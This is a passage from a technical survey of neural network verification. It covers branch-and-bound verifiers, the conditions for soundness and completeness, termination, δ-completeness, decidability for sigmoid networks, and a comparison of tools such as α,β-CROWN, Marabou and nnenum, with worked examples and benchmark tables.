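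| Network | Average time without multipliers | Average time with multipliers | Timeouts without | Timeouts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 695 s | 226 s | 17% | 6% |
| Wide | 496 s | 118 s | 9% | 3% |
| Deep | 106 s | 6 s | 1% | 0% |

The times without multipliers come from earlier reports, so differences in hardware or implementation may explain part of the improvement. Akinwande and colleagues describe branch and bound with these multipliers as the basis of the best complete verifiers in 2026.

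### What a split-based verifier has to satisfy

A verifier can meet the conditions for soundness without meeting those for completeness. CLIPPER, for example, encloses curved functions, such as a vehicle's speed times the cosine of its heading, between piecewise-linear surfaces built on a grid. Splitting along the grid can recover these surfaces but not remove the gap between them and the true function. A subproblem may therefore stay Unknown after every available split, even though every Verified result is correct. On a set of benchmarks, CLIPPER certified six of the eight properties that hold and was inconclusive on the other two.

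Seven premises are enough to make a verifier sound and complete, assuming exact arithmetic. The first three ensure that a Verified answer is correct, the fourth ensures that a Counterexample answer is correct, and the last three ensure that the verifier reaches one of these answers.

1. Every input that satisfies φ belongs to at least one leaf, including after the program deletes or rearranges parts of the tree.
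2. The analyser returns Verified for a leaf only if every input in that leaf gives an output that satisfies ψ.
3. The program closes a leaf only if the analyser has verified it or proved it empty, replaces a split leaf by all of its children, and returns Verified only when no leaf is open.
4. The program returns Counterexample only with an input that satisfies the original φ and whose true output violates ψ.
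5. The program splits an Unknown leaf whenever a split is available, and no path in the tree can continue forever. For ReLU splits, it is enough never to split the same neuron twice on one path.
6. Every call to the analyser ends.
7. The analyser is exact at the leaves. When no split is left, it verifies the leaf if the property holds there, even if the leaf is empty, and otherwise returns an input that violates the property.

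## Termination and guarantees weaker than completeness

ReLU splitting always ends because a network has finitely many neurons, but a verifier that splits the input region can always halve a box again. Input splitting usually finishes anyway, but it can run forever if the smallest output exactly equals the threshold. For this reason, some verifiers have weaker guarantees that allow a small error, depend on another solver, or ensure only that the program stops.

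### A search that never ends

On the region −1 ≤ x ≤ 2, the three-neuron network from the first section outputs 1 − x for negative x and 1 for every other x, so the property o ≥ 1 holds with no margin. Splitting once on h1 = ReLU(x) proves the property, because a linear program that includes the split condition has a minimum of 1 in both leaves.

Halving the interval never settles it. Consider a box from l to u, where l < 0 < u. The relaxed output is lowest at x = 0, where the triangle for h1 is off by u·|l|/(u + |l|), so the analyser's bound is

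o ≥ 1 − u·|l|/(u + |l|).

This is below 1 for every such box, so the verifier has to keep halving until a cut falls exactly on 0. After n rounds, every cut is at −1 + 3k/2ⁿ for some whole number k. That equals 0 only if 3k = 2ⁿ, which is impossible because no power of 2 is divisible by 3.

| Halvings | Box around 0 | Width | Lower bound on o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 2 | 3 | 0.333 |
| 1 | −1 to 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.667 |
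| 2 | −0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.833 |
| 3 | −0.25 to 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.917 |
| 7 | −0.0156 to 0.0078 | 0.0234 | 0.995 |

Boxes that lie entirely to one side of 0 close immediately, because all their neurons are stable and the bound is exact. Only the box with 0 in its interior stays open, and the error of its bound halves with each split but never reaches 0. But on the region −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the first split is at 0, so the search ends.

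Interval arithmetic, a looser analyser, gives only o ≥ 1 − w on a box of width w to the right of 0. Every box on that side therefore stays open, and the number of open boxes roughly doubles with each round.

If the smallest output exceeds the threshold by some margin, halving finishes once the relaxation error in every box falls below that margin. So if the relaxation error shrinks to 0 with the boxes, halving can continue forever on a true property only if the smallest output equals the threshold.

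With a strict inequality, the verifier may instead fail to terminate on false properties. If the minimum output is exactly 1, o > 1 is false, and the verifier has to find an input where the output equals 1. Any x from 0 to 2 works in this example. But the property ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) > 0 fails only at x = 0, and gradient descent can step back and forth across 0 without landing on it. Local robustness also uses a strict inequality, so a verifier that searches for counterexamples this way could keep halving forever on a network that isn't robust.

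### Allowing an error of δ

Suppose the verifier only has to prove o ≥ 1 − δ for some small positive δ. For a box of a given width, the error u·|l|/(u + |l|) is largest when the box is centred on 0, where it equals a quarter of the width. The verifier can therefore prove the bound on any box no wider than 4δ. For δ = 0.01, this limit is 0.04, and seven halvings reduce the width from 3 to 0.0234. Interval arithmetic also finishes, but it needs nine halvings and produces more than 300 boxes.

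Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, turned this idea into a guarantee for Charon, a verifier for local robustness. For each box, Charon does the following:

1. It uses gradient descent to look for an input x* where the margin F is small. F is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. If F(x*) ≤ 0, Charon returns x* as a counterexample.
2. Otherwise it runs an analyser on the box, which may verify it.
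3. If the analyser fails, Charon cuts the box in two and repeats the process on each part.

In this form Charon might never stop, because gradient descent can miss a counterexample however small the box is. Anderson and colleagues change the test in step 1 to F(x*) ≤ δ. They prove that the modified algorithm always ends if the input region has a finite diameter, meaning the greatest distance between two of its points, and two assumptions hold:

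- There is a number λ < 1 such that both parts of every cut box have a diameter less than λ times that of the box.
- For each network there is a constant K such that the set of outputs the analyser allows for a box has a diameter less than K times that of the box.

This is enough because every path of cuts ends. After k cuts, the box's diameter is below λᵏ times the original, so the analyser's set of outputs eventually becomes so small that the margins within it differ by less than δ. That set includes the true output at x*. If F(x*) > δ, every output in the set therefore has a positive margin and the analyser verifies the box. If F(x*) ≤ δ, Charon returns x*.

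Keeping cuts away from the boundary of the box doesn't quite guarantee the first assumption, although Anderson and colleagues say it is an easy way to do so. A program that kept halving the same side of a unit square would never cut at the boundary, yet the diameter would never fall below 1. Always halving the longest side satisfies the assumption, although for a box with 784 equal sides it takes 784 cuts along one path to halve the diameter. The second assumption holds for interval arithmetic, among other analysers. On the three-neuron network, interval arithmetic gives an output range at most three times as wide as the input box, so any K above 3 works.

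A second theorem says what the modified algorithm returns. If it doesn't return Verified, it returns a δ-counterexample, an input in the region where the correct label beats some other label by at most δ. (A tie or a loss also counts.) This is δ-completeness. The result depends on the true margin:

- If the margin is more than δ everywhere, no δ-counterexample exists, so Charon must return Verified.
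- If the property is false, Charon cannot return Verified, because its analyser is sound. The input it returns may still be one that the network classifies correctly, but only by a narrow margin.
- If the property holds by δ or less, either answer is possible.

δ measures a difference in scores, not a distance between inputs, so a δ-counterexample doesn't imply that a real counterexample is nearby, or that one exists at all. By the convention used here, reporting it as a Counterexample can therefore be unsound. The remedy is simple because Charon has already computed F(x*). A program can return Counterexample when F(x*) ≤ 0 and otherwise return Unknown, together with the input and its small margin.

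### Guarantees that depend on another solver

δ-completeness weakens what a theorem promises. A relative guarantee keeps the promise but makes it conditional on a component that the theorem doesn't cover. FocusBranch, the verifier that groups images by which pixels change, hands the subproblems it can't split to a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver. Deng and colleagues prove two theorems about it:

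- **Relative soundness:** if the solver is sound and FocusBranch returns Verified, the network is robust.
- **Relative completeness:** if the solver is sound and complete and the network is robust, FocusBranch returns Verified.

The splitting needs no such condition to terminate. Every split either shrinks the focus set or raises the level, which cannot exceed the number of pixels an attacker may change. After finitely many splits, FocusBranch therefore reaches subproblems that only the solver can settle.

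FocusBranch is complete only if its solver is sound as well as complete, because FocusBranch stops as soon as the solver reports an adversarial example. If that example were false, FocusBranch would reject a robust network.

Time limits on the solver affect both theorems. In the pseudocode, FocusBranch closes a subproblem whenever the solver doesn't report an adversarial example. If the solver ran out of time and the program recorded this as "none found", FocusBranch could return Verified without a proof. The solver must therefore return "none found" only when it has proved that no example exists. A solver that stops before finishing is also not complete, so the second theorem no longer applies. This matters most when verification relies heavily on the solver. Deng and colleagues found that it did for two of the 13 networks in their experiments, even with only three changed pixels, because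 the bounds were so loose.

Relative guarantees suit tools with interchangeable parts. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) is about VERAPAK, which cuts the input region into boxes and passes them to an external verifier chosen by the user. VERAPAK's soundness depends on that verifier meeting a contract. For example, the verifier may report a box as safe only if every input in it is safe, and any counterexample it returns must lie in the box and violate the property.

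### Why splitting neurons is not enough for sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh rises similarly from −1 to 1. Every piece of these functions is curved, so some relaxation error remains after any number of splits.

For example, suppose two neurons both compute σ(x) for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the output o is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, so the property o ≥ 0 holds with no margin. An analyser that relaxes the neurons separately can place the first on its lower line and the second on its upper line. Even with the best choice of lines, the lower bound on o is about −0.0071. Splitting the interval in half raises the worse of the two halves' bounds to −0.0024, but no finite number of splits raises it to 0.

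The analyser proves the weaker property o ≥ −0.001 on the lower half of the interval, and on the upper half after one more cut. Charon's termination argument doesn't require ReLUs, so bisection can also be δ-complete for sigmoid networks if the two assumptions hold.

Branching on smooth functions is still useful in practice. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, which can split a neuron's range at points other than 0. Before verification starts, GenBaB builds a lookup table of split points for many possible ranges of each function, choosing the point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines. On a network with four layers of 100 neurons that use the sine function, GenBaB increased the share of properties verified from 4% to 60%.

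GenBaB's search ends with a proof or a timeout. A better cut reduces the relaxation error without eliminating it, so the search can time out on a true property that holds with no margin, however long the time limit.

### Whether a complete verifier for smooth networks can exist

The sigmoid example shows a limit of one method. A different algorithm might still be sound and complete for all such networks, in which case the verification problem would be decidable.

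For a bounded region, the difficulty again comes from ties, where the smallest output exactly equals the threshold. If the smallest output is above the threshold, a program can prove the property by using ever smaller boxes and more precise arithmetic. If it is below, testing ever finer grids of inputs finds a violation. An algorithm that alternates between these two searches will eventually succeed unless there is a tie. Calculating more digits can't confirm a tie, because it can only show that two numbers differ. For a ReLU network with rational weights, linear programming finds the exact minimum as a fraction, which is easy to compare with the threshold. The outputs of a sigmoid network involve powers of e, which are much harder to compare exactly.

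*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects verification to a question that the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons and the phrases "for all" and "there exists". The exponential function problem is whether an algorithm can still do this when the statements may also use eˣ. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes the problem as unsolved.

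Isac and colleagues consider networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, which is the function ln(ReLU(z) + 1). They prove that verification of these networks is decidable if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer.

In one direction, any verification query can be translated into a statement of the kind Tarski's algorithm would have to decide, because y = σ(x) is equivalent to (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ and similar equations describe the other functions.

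The other direction builds the exponential function out of neurons. For 0 < x < 1,

ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

At x = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0 − 1.0986 + 0.4055 = −0.6931, which is ln 0.5. A query can express the inverse σ⁻¹(x) as a number a such that σ(a) = x. Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, a query can then also express the product of two variables. That is enough to define the function e^(1/(1 + x²)). An algorithm for statements about this function would solve Tarski's problem, by an earlier theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie.

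This second direction relies on NLReLU, which is much less common than the other three functions. For networks without it, a positive answer to Tarski's problem would still provide a complete verifier, but a negative answer would not rule one out. The construction also uses variables that range over all real numbers, whereas most verification queries have a bounded input region.

*Verisig* (2018) shows that verifying sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture says that if complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ are linearly independent over the rationals (no weighted sum of them with rational weights equals 0 unless all the weights are 0), then at least n of the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ and e^z₁, …, e^zₙ are algebraically independent (no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients is 0 when evaluated at them). This would rule out many of the coincidences that could produce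 a tie. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026) still treats the conjecture as unproved. For networks with a single hidden layer, *Verisig* proves decidability without the conjecture, under mild assumptions on the weights.

Allowing a tolerance avoids the problem of ties. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) defines δ-robust verification, in which the answer must be "yes" if some output is within δ of the set of bad outputs and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. The paper proves that this problem is NP-complete for many activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, even if no layer has more than six neurons. The tolerance makes the problem decidable, but the problem is still as hard in the worst case as exact verification of ReLU networks.

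### Stopping after a fixed number of splits

A program can also guarantee that it stops by limiting the number of splits. Davis and colleagues point out that an external verifier may keep returning Unknown for a box on a decision boundary, where the network's classification changes, and that a naive program would split such a box forever. In their model of VERAPAK, each box therefore has a limit on further splits, and its parts get a lower limit. If every split produces c parts and lowers the limit by one, a starting limit of b allows at most 1 + c + c² + … + cᵇ boxes. The search ends whatever the external verifier returns, provided that each call to it ends. Davis and colleagues' machine-checked proof covers the case in which every box stays Unknown.

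The split budget is derived from the precision of 32-bit floating-point numbers, whose smallest positive value is 2⁻¹⁴⁹. If each split divides a box's width by d, a side of initial width W can be split at most K = ⌈log_d(W/2⁻¹⁴⁹)⌉ times. With N inputs, any path contains at most N·K splits. For example, repeatedly halving the interval from −1 to 2 gives K = 151.

After 151 halvings, the property o ≥ 1 is still undecided. In exact arithmetic, the lower bound for the last box is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ below 1. The program has terminated, but it isn't complete because it returns Unknown for a true property.

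A smaller budget can still give useful partial results. After seven halvings, the verifier has proved o ≥ 1 on 99.2% of the interval and o ≥ 0.99 on all of it. The number of splits needed to reach a chosen δ depends on the network, but if the budget is fixed instead, how close the verifier came to a proof is known only at the end.

The program must still return Unknown if even one box is undecided, because all the violations may lie in a tiny part of the region, as they did for o ≤ 1.99 in an earlier example.

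## Which verification algorithms carry which guarantees

Most verifiers for ReLU networks run some form of branch and bound, even if their developers describe them in other terms. Bunel and colleagues showed this for Reluplex, Planet (Ehlers's verifier) and two later tools, ReluVal and Neurify. The guarantees of a branch-and-bound verifier depend on what it splits, how it settles a leaf and what it does when nothing is left to split. All the guarantees in this section assume exact arithmetic.

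### Bound propagation without splitting

The simplest verifiers compute a bound once and stop. SuperSimple, a baseline tool in the 2026 competition, first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then runs two bound propagation methods, CROWN and α-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues report that it returns Verified if the resulting bounds prove the property and Unknown otherwise. SuperSimple is therefore sound but incomplete. The method works for any activation function with known linear bounds, including sigmoid and tanh.

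SuperSimple came ninth of 13 tools, ahead of the complete verifier nnenum, though SuperSimple entered all 30 benchmarks and nnenum entered only 12.

SobolBox, which came twelfth, estimates the range of outputs from samples and local optimisation. The estimated range lies inside the true one, so the tool can miss a violation just outside the estimate. Its developer calls the tool's Verified answers "high-confidence but unsound".

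### What a tighter relaxation can do alone

Bound propagation loses accuracy partly because it treats each neuron separately. The three-neuron network from the first section has the output o = 2·h2 − h1 + h3, where h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x), h3 = ReLU(x + 1) and −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. The triangle relaxation gave a lower bound of 0.5, because it allowed h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0 at x = 0. The real neurons always satisfy h1 − h2 = x, which rules this out. Substituting h1 = x + h2 gives

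o = 2·h2 − (x + h2) + (x + 1) = h2 + 1 ≥ 1.

This is the exact minimum, obtained without splitting. A multi-neuron relaxation has constraints that involve several neurons at once, such as h1 − h2 = x.

One might hope that a strong enough relaxation of this kind would make splitting unnecessary. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that it would not. They consider the tightest possible relaxation that handles one layer at a time, which takes the convex hull of everything the layer can do. Their example has two inputs, each between −1 and 1:

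- u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)
- u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)
- o = |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|

Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs. If u1 or u2 is 0, its term alone contributes 1 to the output. If both neurons are active, u1 + u2 = −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1, so o = 2 − u1 − u2 is at least 1. The true minimum is therefore 1.

The input (−1, −1) gives (u1, u2) = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where o = 0. No input produces this midpoint, but the constraints on the later layers involve only u1 and u2, so they cannot exclude it. The relaxed bound is 0, too low to prove even o ≥ 0.5. Multiplying the output by 1,000 would make the error 1,000. Mao and colleagues prove that such errors can be arbitrarily large on any input polytope.

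The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks and for relaxations that treat any fixed number of consecutive layers together. A relaxation of the whole network at once would be exact, but computing it would amount to solving the original problem.

Splitting removes the error in this example with three leaves:

| u1's neuron | u2's neuron | Possible (u1, u2) | Lower bound on o |
|---|---|---|---|
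| inactive | not split | u1 = 0, u2 from 0 to 2 | 1 |
| active | inactive | u1 from 0 to 2, u2 = 0 | 1 |
| active | active | u1 + u2 ≤ 1, both at least 0 | 1 |

The possible points form two line segments and a triangle. Each of these sets is convex, so the convex hull adds nothing to it.

Mao and colleagues also show that rewriting a network as an equivalent one with polynomially many extra ReLUs makes multi-neuron relaxations exact. No rewriting can do the same for the triangle relaxation, which is inexact for every ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) reports that a single layer can express every continuous piecewise-linear function of one variable in a form that multi-neuron relaxations analyse exactly. Verification remains NP-hard even with rewriting, so unless P = NP, finding the rewritten network or computing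 its convex hulls must take more than polynomial time in the worst case.

### Satisfiability search and integer programming

Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) method, which here means that it combines a search over true-or-false choices with a solver for linear arithmetic. As Bunel and colleagues describe it, Reluplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs the values that break a constraint. It first repairs linear constraints with the simplex method, then tries to repair a ReLU. If it has to repair the same ReLU too often, it splits that neuron into its two phases. In the worst case it splits every neuron, and each leaf is then a linear program that the simplex method can solve. Planet instead assigns phases directly and checks after each choice whether the triangle relaxation still has a solution.

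Reluplex's successor, Marabou, did not enter the 2026 competition, but researchers still use it to test new methods. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) describe it as an SMT-based verifier that runs on ordinary processors and learns from subproblems it has ruled out.

Mixed-integer programming hands the whole search to a general-purpose solver. The encoding gives each unstable neuron an indicator a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

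h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

As before, l and u bound the pre-activation z. If a = 0, the constraints force h = 0 and z ≤ 0. If a = 1, they force h = z and z ≥ 0. The encoding is therefore exact, and when the solver branches on a, it splits on the neuron's phase.

The solver first computes a bound by letting a take any value from 0 to 1. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that this gives a relaxation equivalent to the triangle. In the three-neuron network, h1 has l = −1 and u = 1. At x = 0, a = 1/2 allows h1 = 1/2, but a = 0 and a = 1 do not.

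This method is sound and complete if the solver is and if l and u are true bounds. If a faulty program set u = 0.5 for h1, neither value of a would allow an x above 0.5. The solver would then skip a quarter of the region and could return a false Verified.

### Branch and bound with linear programs

Bunel and colleagues' own algorithms use a linear program to compute a lower bound for each subproblem. They keep the lowest output found so far and drop any subproblem whose lower bound exceeds it, since that subproblem cannot contain the minimum. To decide a property instead of finding the minimum, they start this value at 0 and drop a subproblem once its lower bound is above 0.

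BaBSR splits on ReLU phases, chooses the neuron with a fast estimate, and bounds each part with a linear program, so it is sound and complete. Two other versions cut the input box. BaB halves the longest side, whereas BaBSB estimates the effect of cutting each side and picks the cut that most improves the worse half.

Bunel and colleagues count all three as complete, but the claim is weaker for the two that split the input box. Their general algorithm stops when its upper and lower bounds on the minimum differ by less than a chosen ε, so it finds the minimum only to within ε. If the minimum exactly equals the threshold, splitting the input box may never prove or disprove the property (see the previous section). The same limit applies to ReluVal, which also splits the input box.

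### Branch and bound on graphics processors

α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, bounds many leaves at once on a graphics processor. It uses β-CROWN, Wang and colleagues' method for adding split conditions through multipliers. Its developers say in Ladner and colleagues' report that the tool also adds cutting planes, uses GenBaB to split other nonlinear functions, and applies mixed-integer programming to smaller networks. Its guarantee therefore depends on the configuration. The method is complete for ReLU networks under the premises given earlier, but only sound for networks with smooth activation functions.

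The runner-up, vibecheck, combines similar techniques. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. They call it a decision procedure, which implies that it settles every query it accepts. PyRAT, which placed third, encloses the outputs in zonotopes (symmetric polytopes that are easy to pass through a layer).

### Multi-neuron relaxations inside branch and bound

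Multi-neuron relaxations are still useful despite Mao and colleagues' theorem, because a tighter bound can close a subproblem before it needs many splits. MN-BaB combines them with branch and bound. In comparisons by Zhou and colleagues, MN-BaB verified 19 properties on one set of benchmarks from 2022 and β-CROWN verified 20. MN-BaB took about ten times as long on average, though the measurements came from different hardware. It was not among the 2026 entrants.

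Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, reduce computation by selecting only two or three neurons at a time. A group of two yields 4 constraints of each form, a group of three yields 20, and a group of four would yield 72. To compute a constraint, they consider every combination of the neurons' phases and keep the weakest bound, which holds for all of them.

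They added the method to Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness queries, with a limit of 235 minutes each:

| Initial bounds | Queries solved |
|---|---|
| Single-neuron relaxation (DeepPoly) | 202 |
| Multi-neuron constraints for a few neurons | 301 |
| Multi-neuron constraints for nearly all neurons | 94 |

The last version did worst because computing the constraints took so long. In every version, Marabou used the new bounds only before the first split and returned to DeepPoly afterwards. Shmuel and Katz prove that the tightened bounds are sound, but completeness still comes from Marabou's search.

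### Clause learning and set-based splitting

NeuralSAT, which came fourth, uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from solvers for Boolean formulas. It assigns phases to ReLUs while a separate component checks whether a violation is still possible. If not, NeuralSAT learns a clause that prevents the search from repeating the conflicting combination. The developers state no guarantee in their competition entry. On ReLU networks, the method is complete if that component gives a definite answer once every phase is fixed.

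The nnenum tool passes sets of inputs through the network instead of bounds. It represents them as star sets, which are affine images of sets defined by linear inequalities. An affine layer maps one star set to another exactly. When a set reaches a neuron whose pre-activation can have either sign, nnenum can cut the set at z = 0 and continue with both parts. In the three-neuron network, h1 cuts the interval at x = 0. The part with x ≥ 0 produces only the output 1, and the part with x ≤ 0 produces the outputs from 1 to 2. These are exactly the network's possible outputs, and linear programs can check them against ψ. To save time, nnenum tries coarser sets first. Its developers state that this preserves completeness.

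NNV, which came fifth, also uses star sets and can construct the complete set of counterexamples. But it includes another method, based on conformal prediction, whose guarantees are only probabilistic. Users therefore need to know which method produced a result to know what it guarantees.

### The algorithms compared

The guarantees in the table require correct bounds and solvers and no time limit.

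| Algorithm or tool | Activation functions | What it splits | What settles a leaf | Guarantee | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | any with linear bounds | nothing | bound propagation | sound, incomplete | Ladner and colleagues |
| Reluplex, Marabou | ReLU; Marabou accepts others | ReLU phases | simplex method, with DeepPoly in Marabou | sound and complete for ReLU | Katz and colleagues; Swisa and Katz |
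| Mixed-integer programming | piecewise linear | indicators for ReLU phases | the solver's linear programs | sound and complete | Bunel and colleagues |
| BaBSR | piecewise linear | ReLU phases | linear program | sound and complete | Bunel and colleagues |
| BaB, BaBSB | piecewise linear | input box | linear program | sound; finds the minimum to within ε | Bunel and colleagues |
| α,β-CROWN | ReLU and many others | ReLU phases, ranges of other functions | bound propagation with multipliers; integer programming for small networks | sound; complete for ReLU | Wang and colleagues; Ladner and colleagues |
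| MN-BaB | ReLU | ReLU phases | multi-neuron relaxation | sound; complete if exact at the leaves | Zhou and colleagues |
| Marabou with partial multi-neuron bounds | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax and others | as in Marabou | as in Marabou | as in Marabou | Shmuel and Katz |
| NeuralSAT | ReLU and others | ReLU phases | relaxation and linear programs | none stated; complete for ReLU if exact at the leaves | Ladner and colleagues |
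| nnenum | ReLU | star sets, at z = 0 | linear program | sound and complete | Ladner and colleagues |
| PyRAT | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax and others | inputs or ReLU phases | zonotopes | sound; completeness not stated | Ladner and colleagues |

### Choices that cannot cause a wrong answer

Much research on these tools concerns which neuron to split next. This choice cannot cause a wrong answer, because the two phases of any neuron cover the whole subproblem. A branching heuristic can therefore use rough estimates that would be unacceptable in a bound.

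In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) use a spurious counterexample to choose which neuron to split. They compare two neurons that affect the output equally, one with a pre-activation z between −2 and 18 and the other with z between −4 and 4. If the spurious counterexample has z = 8 at the first neuron and z = 0 at the second, the relaxation errors are 1 and 2 respectively. Splitting the second neuron therefore removes more of the error, although a heuristic that splits the widest range would pick the first.

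Li and colleagues find the spurious counterexample quickly by minimising a linear bound over the input box. This calculation doesn't enforce the split conditions, so the resulting point may lie outside the current subproblem. This is harmless because the point only helps to rank the neurons, and the verifier runs the real network on it before reporting a violation.

A trained model can also choose the splits. Swisa and Katz trained one for Marabou using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. The penalty for a split is the number of further splits needed below it, divided by the largest number possible. The model first imitated existing heuristics and then learned from its own searches. Training took about two hours in total. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the model cut the average verification time by 5.88% to 56.20%, depending on the experiment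 and the heuristic it replaced.

A badly trained model would slow Marabou down but could not make it return a false Verified. This relies on two safeguards outside the model. The model may choose only neurons whose phase is not yet fixed, so the search still ends. The model also picks which of that neuron's two phases to examine first, but Marabou must still examine the other.

A verifier can visit open leaves in any order and still be sound, as long as it returns Verified only when none remain. Zhang and colleagues developed Oliva, which first visits the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. A subproblem's score rises with the number of splits already made and with how far its relaxed bound falls below zero. A verified leaf scores −∞, and each parent takes the higher score of its two children. Oliva returns Verified only when the root's score reaches −∞, which requires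 every leaf to be verified. A second version sometimes picks a child at random, so that a misleading score doesn't trap the search in one part of the tree.

Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing tools on handwritten digits and up to 80 times faster on small colour photographs. It helped most when the property was false, because one counterexample ends the search. If the property is true, the verifier has to close every leaf, whatever order it visits them in.

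The choice of splits and the order of visits can still affect completeness. As shown earlier, the choice of splits can turn Verified into Unknown if the analyser isn't exact at the leaves. The order matters when the tree can grow forever, as it can when a verifier cuts the input box. A search that always returns to the same unsettled box may never reach a counterexample in another.

### Cuts, learned clauses and pruning rules

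Anything that removes part of the search space can make a verifier unsound. An added constraint is safe if every counterexample in the subproblem satisfies it, because the constraint then removes only inputs that satisfy the property.

Closing a subproblem after analysing only a relaxation meets this test. Gokavarapu proves this for verifiers that replace relaxed ReLUs with exact ones a few at a time. Each replacement can only remove solutions, so if a relaxed version has no solution, neither does the exact one.

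Zhou and colleagues' method, BICCOS, turns each verified subproblem into a constraint for the rest of the search. Suppose the verifier has proved the property wherever neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, which in terms of the indicators means

a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1.

Such a constraint, called a cutting plane or cut, excludes exactly one combination of phases. If the verified subproblem instead had neuron 1 active and neuron 3 inactive, the cut would be a₁ − a₃ ≤ 0. In general, the sum of the indicators for the active neurons, minus the sum for the inactive ones, must be at most the number of active neurons minus one.

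A cut is valid only for the property that produced it. In the three-neuron network, both leaves of the split on h1 satisfy o ≥ 0.8. One cut excludes h1 being active and the other excludes it being inactive, so together they exclude every input. That is correct for o ≥ 0.8, which has no counterexamples. But a program that kept the cuts while checking o ≥ 1.1 would wrongly return Verified, because x = 0.5 gives an output of 1.

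These cuts don't help the search that produced them if they are used directly. Every other leaf of the tree differs from the verified one in the phase of at least one split neuron, so it already satisfies the cut. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping the splits that seem to contribute least and recomputing the bound with the rest. If the bound still proves the property, the remaining splits give a stronger cut. Without recomputing the bound, BICCOS could exclude inputs that the verifier had never checked.

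A valid cut can still cause errors if the analyser handles it incorrectly. An earlier method, GCP-CROWN, took its cuts from an integer-programming solver. Its formula for bound propagation did not account for indicators that branching had already fixed at 0 or 1. Zhou and colleagues warn that this omission could give incorrect results with cuts like theirs, and they prove that an extended formula gives a valid lower bound. On one hard image classifier, BICCOS verified 54.5% of images, compared with 47.5% for β-CROWN. At most 65% could be verified, because known attacks succeeded on the rest.

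Marabou learns similar facts by examining why a subproblem is impossible. In the earlier example with h2 = ReLU(0.2 − x), h1 and h2 cannot both be inactive. If a subproblem assumes that both are inactive, those two splits are enough to rule it out, even if it includes many others. Marabou can therefore learn that h1 or h2 must be active. Davis and Wu explain that Marabou identifies the responsible splits from a proof that the linear constraints contradict each other.

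### Lookahead lemmas

Davis and Wu's own method looks for such facts before the search begins. For each unstable neuron, it assumes each phase in turn and tightens the bounds on the other neurons. If one phase proves impossible, the neuron must be in the other. If a phase forces another neuron into a particular phase, the method records the implication. In the original three-neuron network, assuming that h1 is active gives x ≥ 0. The pre-activation of h2 is then at most 0, so "h1 active" implies "h2 inactive".

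If the splits at a node contradict these lemmas, the verifier can drop the node without computing a bound. The lemmas can also shorten cuts. For example, a cut that excludes "h1 active, h2 inactive and h3 active" can omit h2 if a lemma shows that h2 is inactive whenever h1 is active. Davis and Wu prove that both uses are sound if the method that tightens the bounds is sound. Stopping that method early saves time and only reduces the number of lemmas.

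A fact that holds in one subproblem may be false in another. For example, when the verifier splits the three-neuron network, h2 is always inactive in the part where h1 is active. If the verifier recorded this for the whole region, it would drop every negative x. It could then return Verified for o ≤ 1.5, although x = −1 gives an output of 2. Davis and Wu avoid this error by repeating their procedure only when no branching decision is in force. At that point, every phase already fixed follows from the original query, so the new lemmas hold everywhere.

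They tested the method in two verifiers. The table shows how many properties each verifier proved with and without the lemmas.

| Verifier | Benchmark | Proved without lemmas | Proved with lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | aircraft collision avoidance | 99 | 124 |
| Marabou | handwritten digits | 102 | 137 |
| Marabou | sentence classification | 242 | 266 |
| α,β-CROWN | small colour photographs, three networks | 274 | 279 |
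| α,β-CROWN | TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 |

Marabou gained much more than α,β-CROWN, but on sentence classification it found fewer counterexamples with the lemmas (575) than without them (596). Davis and Wu attribute this to the lemmas slightly changing the search order, so Marabou can reach a subproblem with a counterexample later and run out of time.

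## Reusing the leaves when the network changes

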